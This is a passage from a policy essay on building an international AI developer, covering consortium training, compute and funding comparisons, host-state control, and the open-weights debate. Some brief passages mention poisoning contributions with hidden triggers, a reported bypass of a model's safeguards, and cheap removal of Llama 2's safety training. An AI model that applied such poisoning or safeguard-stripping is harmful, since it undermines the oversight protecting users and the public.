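1. A coordinator sends every partner the same base model.
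2. Each partner trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps. In each step, the program adjusts the weights once.
3. The partner subtracts the original weights from its new ones and sends back only the difference.
4. The coordinator checks the differences, averages them and adds the result to the base model.
5. The partners receive the new base model and start again.

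In its simplest form, the fourth step is

new weights = old weights + r × (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ)

where d is a partner's difference, s is that partner's share of the average, and r controls how far the base model moves. The shares add up to 1. Suppose that training in India raises one of the weights by 0.4 and training in Australia lowers it by 0.2. With equal shares and r = 1, the weight rises by 0.1. If India's share is 75%, it rises by 0.25.

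The shares are therefore a form of weighted voting on each of the model's billions of numbers. A partner could have an equal vote on the board and still have almost no effect on the model. Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* lists as open questions how to set the shares without letting anyone capture the project and who decides how often to merge. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes an early prototype that rejects contributions below a minimum quality and caps the influence of any one partner. Intelsat similarly capped votes, but a cap on training also wastes some of what the largest partner has learned.

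### What the partners lose in efficiency

Ordinary training links thousands of chips with very fast cables so that they can combine their results at almost every step. This would be impractical between countries. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending them takes 19 minutes and receiving the merged version takes another 19. If a step takes ten seconds and partners merge after each one, their chips are idle more than 99% of the time. Merging after every 500 steps reduces the idle time to about 31%, and after every 2,000 steps to 10%. Compression and faster connections would reduce it further.

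When partners merge their models only rarely, the models drift apart because each adapts to its own data. Averaging two models that have learned different things can damage both. In Tapestry's first experiments, which finished on 1 September 2026, the result was about a third worse when the partners halved the number of merges but did the same total amount of training.

Unequal computers caused another problem. BharatGen's site in India had more chips and a better network than Monash's in Australia, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Monash. Waiting for more would have left the Indian site's chips idle. Training did continue when a site lost its connection, which is an advantage over a single cluster that stops when a vital part fails.

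Every partner also has to hold the complete model in memory. With common methods, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and many more to finish in a reasonable time. Most countries have no public computing centre that large. Consortium training would not by itself let them join the training run, but they could still contribute data and testers, or share a centre with their neighbours.

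### What the partners have to trust

Data that partners keep on their own computers is not entirely private. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from a model's updates at a single training step. An update that combines thousands of steps reveals much less about any one example, but the model can still memorise a passage and repeat it later. Partners can add random noise to hide individual records, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

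Partners can also encrypt the differences so that the coordinator sees only the total. The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assigns this method to a working group on security. The method conflicts with another safeguard, because the workshop in Paris wanted reviewers to inspect each contribution and reverse bad ones, and a coordinator that sees only the total cannot tell which partner spoiled it.

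Inspection is also limited, because reviewers abroad may not be allowed to read the malicious documents that planted a hidden trigger. A contribution is easy to reverse on the day it arrives, but six months later every partner has trained further on a base model that included it. Removing its influence completely would then mean going back to the earlier version and repeating the work.

The Tapestry experiments also tested cultural tuning, which is further training on material from a particular culture. Tuning changed how the model answered surveys about values but had no significant effect on its behavior in open-ended use. A month later, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) announced that teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" for Indian and Vietnamese cultures. The project deserves credit for publishing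 the less favorable results, and a government that wants a model to reflect its culture should rely on them rather than the announcement. The government should also test the model in conversation, because a survey may show only that the model has learned the expected answers.

### The supporters' answer

Supporters reply that distributed training is improving fast. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that eight groups of chips could train a model together while communicating 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality, though their largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect led a training run across three continents that produced a model with 10 billion parameters. By March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026).

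Covenant-72B is the supporters' strongest evidence, because strangers could join the training run without approval. Software scored their updates before merging them. The model's results are roughly level with those of Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. But the participants trained on public text, so the software could test whether an update improved the model on the data its sender had received. That check would be much harder for a consortium training on secret national data.

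The amount of computation in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies this rule to four models, counting only the parameters active for each token. The figure for Grok 4, a model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a third-party estimate.

| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Computation (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
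| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Not published | Not published | About 500 |

Training Covenant-72B took only slightly more computation than training BLOOM had four years earlier, and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Apertus took about an eightieth as much as Grok 4. Distributed training has progressed to a scale that was impressive in 2022, but a frontier model requires far more computation.

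Computation explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, needed about half as much computation as Apertus and came out nine months earlier. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, while the first version of Apertus scored roughly 70%. DeepSeek-V3 had a more efficient design, and its developers did more work on it after the main training. Apertus's developers also chose to give up some performance by covering many languages and leaving out websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

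MMLU is now too easy to separate the best models, and companies test theirs on long programming and research tasks instead. The Swiss team hopes to make Apertus 2.0 better at programming, mathematics and independent work on tasks with many steps. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes the current models as competitive with top open models of the same size, but the strongest open-weight models from companies are at least about ten times as large. Schlag told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is sensible for a Swiss public service, but it means Apertus does not do the job of an international frontier developer.

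### Dividing the work

Collaborators have had most success with work that they can do separately and check locally. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, asked members of Masakhane, an African research community, to suggest sites in their languages. The pilot found more than 28 million new pages, according to the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. In a related project, 80 native speakers helped build a data set for recognising 109 languages. Translation and evaluation can be split up just as well, as the Romansh speakers showed. So can local adaptation, since Singapore's engineers could work on Apertus without delaying anyone in Lugano.

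An international developer could hand over these tasks from the start, along with budgets and the right to publish critical test results. But large training runs have stayed under one team's control. Even Tapestry plans to have contributions merged centrally, and although strangers joined the run that trained Covenant-72B, the company Covenant AI designed it.

Organisers have also kept control of release decisions, but consortium training could make those decisions hard to enforce. Every partner receives the complete base model in each cycle, so any of them could publish it or have it stolen after the others had voted to keep it closed. This hardly matters for a project that intends to release everything. But a developer that might train a model too dangerous to release would have to keep the weights at a few jointly guarded sites, which would again limit partners elsewhere to supplying data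 and tests.

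## Who pays, who hosts and who benefits

A few guarded sites with enough chips to train frontier models would cost far more each year than the UN, CERN or the Wikimedia Foundation spends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The table compares this with the budget reported in the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*, the payments listed in CERN's *2026 annual contributions*, and the Wikimedia Foundation's audited spending.

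| Organisation | What the figure covers | US$ billions | How long it would pay for OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | All spending, year to June 2026 | 0.22 | 38 hours |
| CERN | Contributions from members and associates, 2026 | 1.6 | 12 days |
| United Nations | Regular budget, 2026 | 3.45 | 25 days |
| OpenAI | Computing only, 2026 | 50 | One year |

The CERN figure is converted at $1.25 to the Swiss franc. The UN figure excludes peacekeeping and the agencies that raise their own money. It is also shrinking, and António Guterres has proposed $3.3 billion for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

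A new developer could probably manage on less than OpenAI spends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users, who now number around a billion, and the rest to research and training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. So $20 billion a year might be enough to reach the frontier today, but not for long. OpenAI expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025 to at least ten in 2027.

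An AI developer also has less freedom to cut its spending than a charity like Wikimedia. A contributor to The Signpost put salaries at $114 million of a $208 million Wikimedia budget, and a charity that runs short of money can postpone hiring. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure in agreements lasting one to 20 years. It must make many of those payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

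### Dividing the bill by the UN scale

Governments have already agreed on one way of sharing costs, the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The table applies it to a $50 billion budget. The last column gives each country's bill if the United States left, the total stayed the same, and shares were still capped at 22% for any member and 0.01% for the least developed countries.

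| Country | Share on the UN scale | Annual bill | Bill after the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $11.0 billion | None |
| China | 20.004% | $10.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Japan | 6.930% | $3.47 billion | $4.66 billion |
| Germany | 5.692% | $2.85 billion | $3.83 billion |
| India | 1.106% | $553 million | $744 million |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $18.5 million | $24.9 million |
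| Ethiopia | 0.010% | $5 million | $5 million |

Japan would owe slightly more than the UN's entire regular budget, while Lesotho and 27 other countries on the minimum rate would owe $500,000 each.

An American withdrawal would leave a gap of $11 billion. China could cover only $1 billion of it before reaching the contribution ceiling, so nearly every other member's bill would rise by about 34%. The remaining members could instead cut the budget from $50 billion to $39 billion. But if the developer owed $30 billion under fixed contracts for chips and data centres, the whole cut would fall on the other $20 billion, removing more than half of the money for staff, safety tests and everything else. If China left as well, the budget would drop to $29 billion, less than the fixed contracts cost.

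A lower ceiling would make the developer less dependent on any one member, but other members would have to pay more from the start. With a 10% ceiling, the developer would lose only $5 billion if the United States withdrew. Japan, however, would owe about $4.8 billion from the first day, more than it would owe under the UN's ceiling after an American withdrawal.

A large payer can also do this damage without leaving, as unpaid dues at the UN show. In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN stops crediting members with unspent money it never received, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The trial removes one cause of the UN's cash shortage but doesn't make members pay what they owe.

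Governments could afford $50 billion, which is less than 2% of the $2.7 trillion they spent on their armed forces in 2024. Assessed contributions also give them the most orderly form of control, because members agree on the amounts and the votes in advance. But governments have never paid for an international laboratory on anything like this scale.

### Gifts, fees, loans and borrowed chips

Donations would bring in much less. Donors' latest pledges to the Global Fund come to under $4 billion a year, and few causes attract more. Donors can also have influence without a vote, because the recipient has to consider whether they will give again. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of dozens of UN bodies and cut millions of dollars in voluntary funding, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s major donor syndrome*.

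User fees can already raise enough money to fund a large AI developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier and nearly twice what it spent on computing. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. But a new developer would have to build a competitive model before it could charge users, so fees couldn't fund its first few years.

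Fees also give customers influence, and the biggest customers are mostly businesses that want software written. According to Anthropic's filing, its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and 48% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build or sell competing models. The second figure is more worrying for a developer that wants independence. An international developer that lived on fees would have far more reason to improve its models' programming than their Chichewa, the main language of Malawi. But it could survive if a member stopped paying.

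Loans can provide a lot of money early. In one recent type of deal, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. For an international developer, member governments could back the debt instead. The World Bank's main lending arm has borrowed $50 billion or more in a year, backed by its members' promises.

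The World Bank lends the money it borrows to governments that repay it, whereas an AI developer would spend it on chips that wear out or become obsolete. A $50 billion loan at 5% interest, repaid over the four years that chips might last, costs $14.1 billion a year. If the developer took out a new loan of this size every year, its repayments would reach $56 billion by the fourth year, more than the $50 billion it borrowed that year. Loans would therefore let the developer spend earlier, but it would still need income to repay them. Lenders rarely ask for votes, but a government that guaranteed most of the debt could gain influence by threatening not to guarantee the next loan.

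Computing in kind means that a government or company lends its chips instead of paying money. This is the quickest way to start, because the chips are already running. It can also provide computing on a very large scale; OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Lending chips also gives the lender the most direct control, because it can take them back in the middle of a training run.

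A non-profit can't sell shares, so a mixture of these sources is probably the best substitute. Loans guaranteed by many members could buy the first sites, and fees could repay them. Assessed contributions could then fund work that no large customer will pay for, such as support for small languages and independent safety testing. That work might cost a few billion dollars a year, which is closer to what governments have been willing to pay.

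### The host state's hold

A country that hosts the data centres can also stop them through its courts, police and regulators, or by withholding permits and electricity. Few countries could host a site as large as OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, which would supply about 1.5 million American homes or most of Kenya's peak demand. Those that could may still refuse. From about 2022, for example, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin because the network there was short of capacity.

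The United States can also use chip exports to put pressure on data centres in other countries. American export rules can cover chips made abroad with American technology, so moving a data centre to Switzerland or Kenya doesn't avoid them. Cutting off the supply works slowly, because installed chips keep running and the developer would fall behind only as they aged. An export control on the finished model works within hours, as it did for Anthropic and its customers in June 2026.

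On 2 June, a White House order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models within hours.

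The government did not publish its legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on export regulations that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose such a control on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and had done so before to block chip sales to China. Just Security, a legal analysis site, called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

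David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and potentially produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced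 AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An international developer in the United States would have been in a worse position than Anthropic. When people use a model remotely, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so an export control on the weights alone would not affect most customers. It would, however, bar foreign employees from working on the model. Most of an international developer's engineers would be foreigners in any country that hosted it, so a single letter imposing such a control could stop most of them from working on its models.

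Still, somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. In June one government used that kind of power worldwide, and users in other countries could not challenge it.

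### Restraining the host

A host agreement is a treaty in which the host promises not to interfere with an organisation's buildings, staff or work. In 1988, a federal judge refused to enforce Congress's order to close the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) mission to the UN, because the UN's agreement with the United States protected the mission. Later that year, the US government denied a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, despite the agreement, and the General Assembly had to move to Geneva to hear him speak. If a host broke its agreement with an AI developer, the developer could not move its data centre as the UN moved that meeting.

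The developer's agreement with its host country would have to protect its electricity supply, foreign engineers and users abroad, as well as its premises. A powerful host is unlikely to give up its right to act in an emergency, so a time limit on such action is more realistic than a ban. The agreement might let the host suspend a model for 14 days, after which the suspension would lapse unless an independent panel renewed it. The host could still break the agreement, but it would do so openly and have to explain itself to every other member.

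Spreading the data centres over several countries gives each host less to gain from breaking its word. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest no more than five linked campuses, with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips in total, to compete by 2026. Each superchip does roughly the work of five H100s, the older chip that analysts use as a unit, so the total would equal about a million H100s, slightly less than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the five campuses were equal in size, a host that shut one down would remove a fifth of the computing power. The American government could remove half under the plan that Forethought published, because that plan puts half of the capacity in the United States.

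Spreading the computing over several sites works best for models that people are already using. Each site can hold a complete copy, so if one closes, the others can serve its users, though more slowly. A training run spread over several sites needs very fast links or it loses efficiency, and one closure could interrupt it. The developer would also have to guard every extra copy of the weights. Five sites full of Nvidia chips would still depend on the same American export rules.

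Shared authority over the sites also requires a limit on each host's power. If every host can stop everything, each has the power that the United States used in June. A reasonable compromise would let each host close only the site on its own territory and leave a worldwide stop to the safety officer. A government could still send soldiers into a data centre, but the rest of the developer would carry on without that government.

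### What would reach Malawi

Malawi has about 22 million people, very little computing capacity and one of the lowest incomes in the world. Fewer than a third of its people use the internet. Under the UN scale it would owe $1.5 million of a $50 billion budget.

Cheap remote access would help countries like Malawi soonest, because they would need no chips of their own. Forethought's plan offers this access to countries that stop training frontier models, along with trade in AI products and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. People already online and comfortable in English would gain most. A service that worked by voice on an ordinary phone would reach many more. But a provider can cut off access within hours, so a hospital relying on it would need guaranteed notice and a second site as backup.

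Open weights would protect Malawi from being cut off, as long as someone could run the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion parameters needs 25 such chips, or about seven if compressed to half a byte per parameter. A machine with eight of these chips costs very roughly $300,000, which a university might manage with a grant, but it would serve a limited number of people at a time. Even without a data centre of its own, Malawi could rent chips abroad and switch to another provider if one cut it off.

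Local adaptation might do more for most Malawians, because a model that handles Chichewa badly is of little use to them at any price. The computing costs little compared with a full training run. Recordings, texts and people who can judge the answers are scarce, and the developer would have to pay for them. China's 5,000 training places would train few people per country. They are spread over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, which comes to seven or eight people a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN.

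Malawi could receive a share of the developer's revenue without hosting any computers, but how much each country receives depends heavily on the formula. Suppose the developer had a surplus of $10 billion to share among the UN's 193 members. The table shows each country's payment, with the amount per person in brackets.

| Country | Same sum for every country | Same sum for every person | Half by each method |
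|---|---|---|---|
| India | $52 million ($0.04) | $1.8 billion ($1.23) | $922 million ($0.64) |
| Malawi | $52 million ($2.39) | $27 million ($1.23) | $39 million ($1.81) |
| Nauru | $52 million (about $4,300) | $15,000 ($1.23) | $26 million (about $2,200) |

Equal payments per person are the easiest to defend, although the cost of sending each Malawian $1.23 would use up a good part of the money. Equal payments per country would nearly double Malawi's total, but would give Nauru's small population a disproportionate amount per person. A better formula would take income into account, as the UN does when it sets members' dues.

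These sums are all small compared with the benefit AI might bring to a health service, and they assume a surplus far above Anthropic's operating profit of about $1 billion in its best reported quarter. If $1 billion were shared, Malawi would get $3–5 million. Revenue sharing becomes important only if AI companies grow far more profitable than they are now, but that is also when poor countries could lose most by having no claim to a share. A non-profit can't pay dividends to the governments that control it, so it would have to pay the money out as charity. Reddel and Pataki's laboratory would pay dividends to the companies and countries that joined, so a non-profit could copy only their other proposal, to share its data and research with participants.

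### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights point out that everyone who used Fable lost it on 12 June, but nobody could have switched off a copy running on a user's own machine. A government that holds the weights can keep patients' records in the country, adapt the model without permission, and keep using it after a dispute with the developer, its host or the other members. If the international developer keeps its weights closed, countries will probably turn to China's cheap open models, whose training they cannot influence.

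Opponents of releasing model weights object that a release is permanent. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models with one chip and less than $200. If a later model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, even a unanimous vote of the members could not recall it. Poor countries may suffer more than most from misuse because they have fewer security specialists to protect services such as mobile money.

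The danger of releasing a model depends largely on what it adds to the models that anyone can already download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which it described as the largest open model in the world. Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 but outperformed GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said was one of the public models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. An international developer would add little danger by releasing a model weaker than Kimi K3, but releasing a much stronger one would give everyone abilities that had previously been available only under a company's supervision.

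A weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can say its own release goes only slightly beyond the last one. After ten such releases, the public has a far more dangerous model and nobody has decided to allow it. The international developer's members could guard against this by deciding in advance which abilities they would never release, whatever other developers did.

For everything else, delaying the release of the weights would meet many of the objections. The developer could offer a new model remotely for six months or so, let defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses, and release the weights if testers found no dangerous ability that public models lacked. Users would still depend on the centre during those months, so they would need access through more than one country. Malawi would lose little by waiting, since it could hardly run the largest models anyway. It has more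 use for a small model that works well in Chichewa, which the developer could release at once with much less risk.
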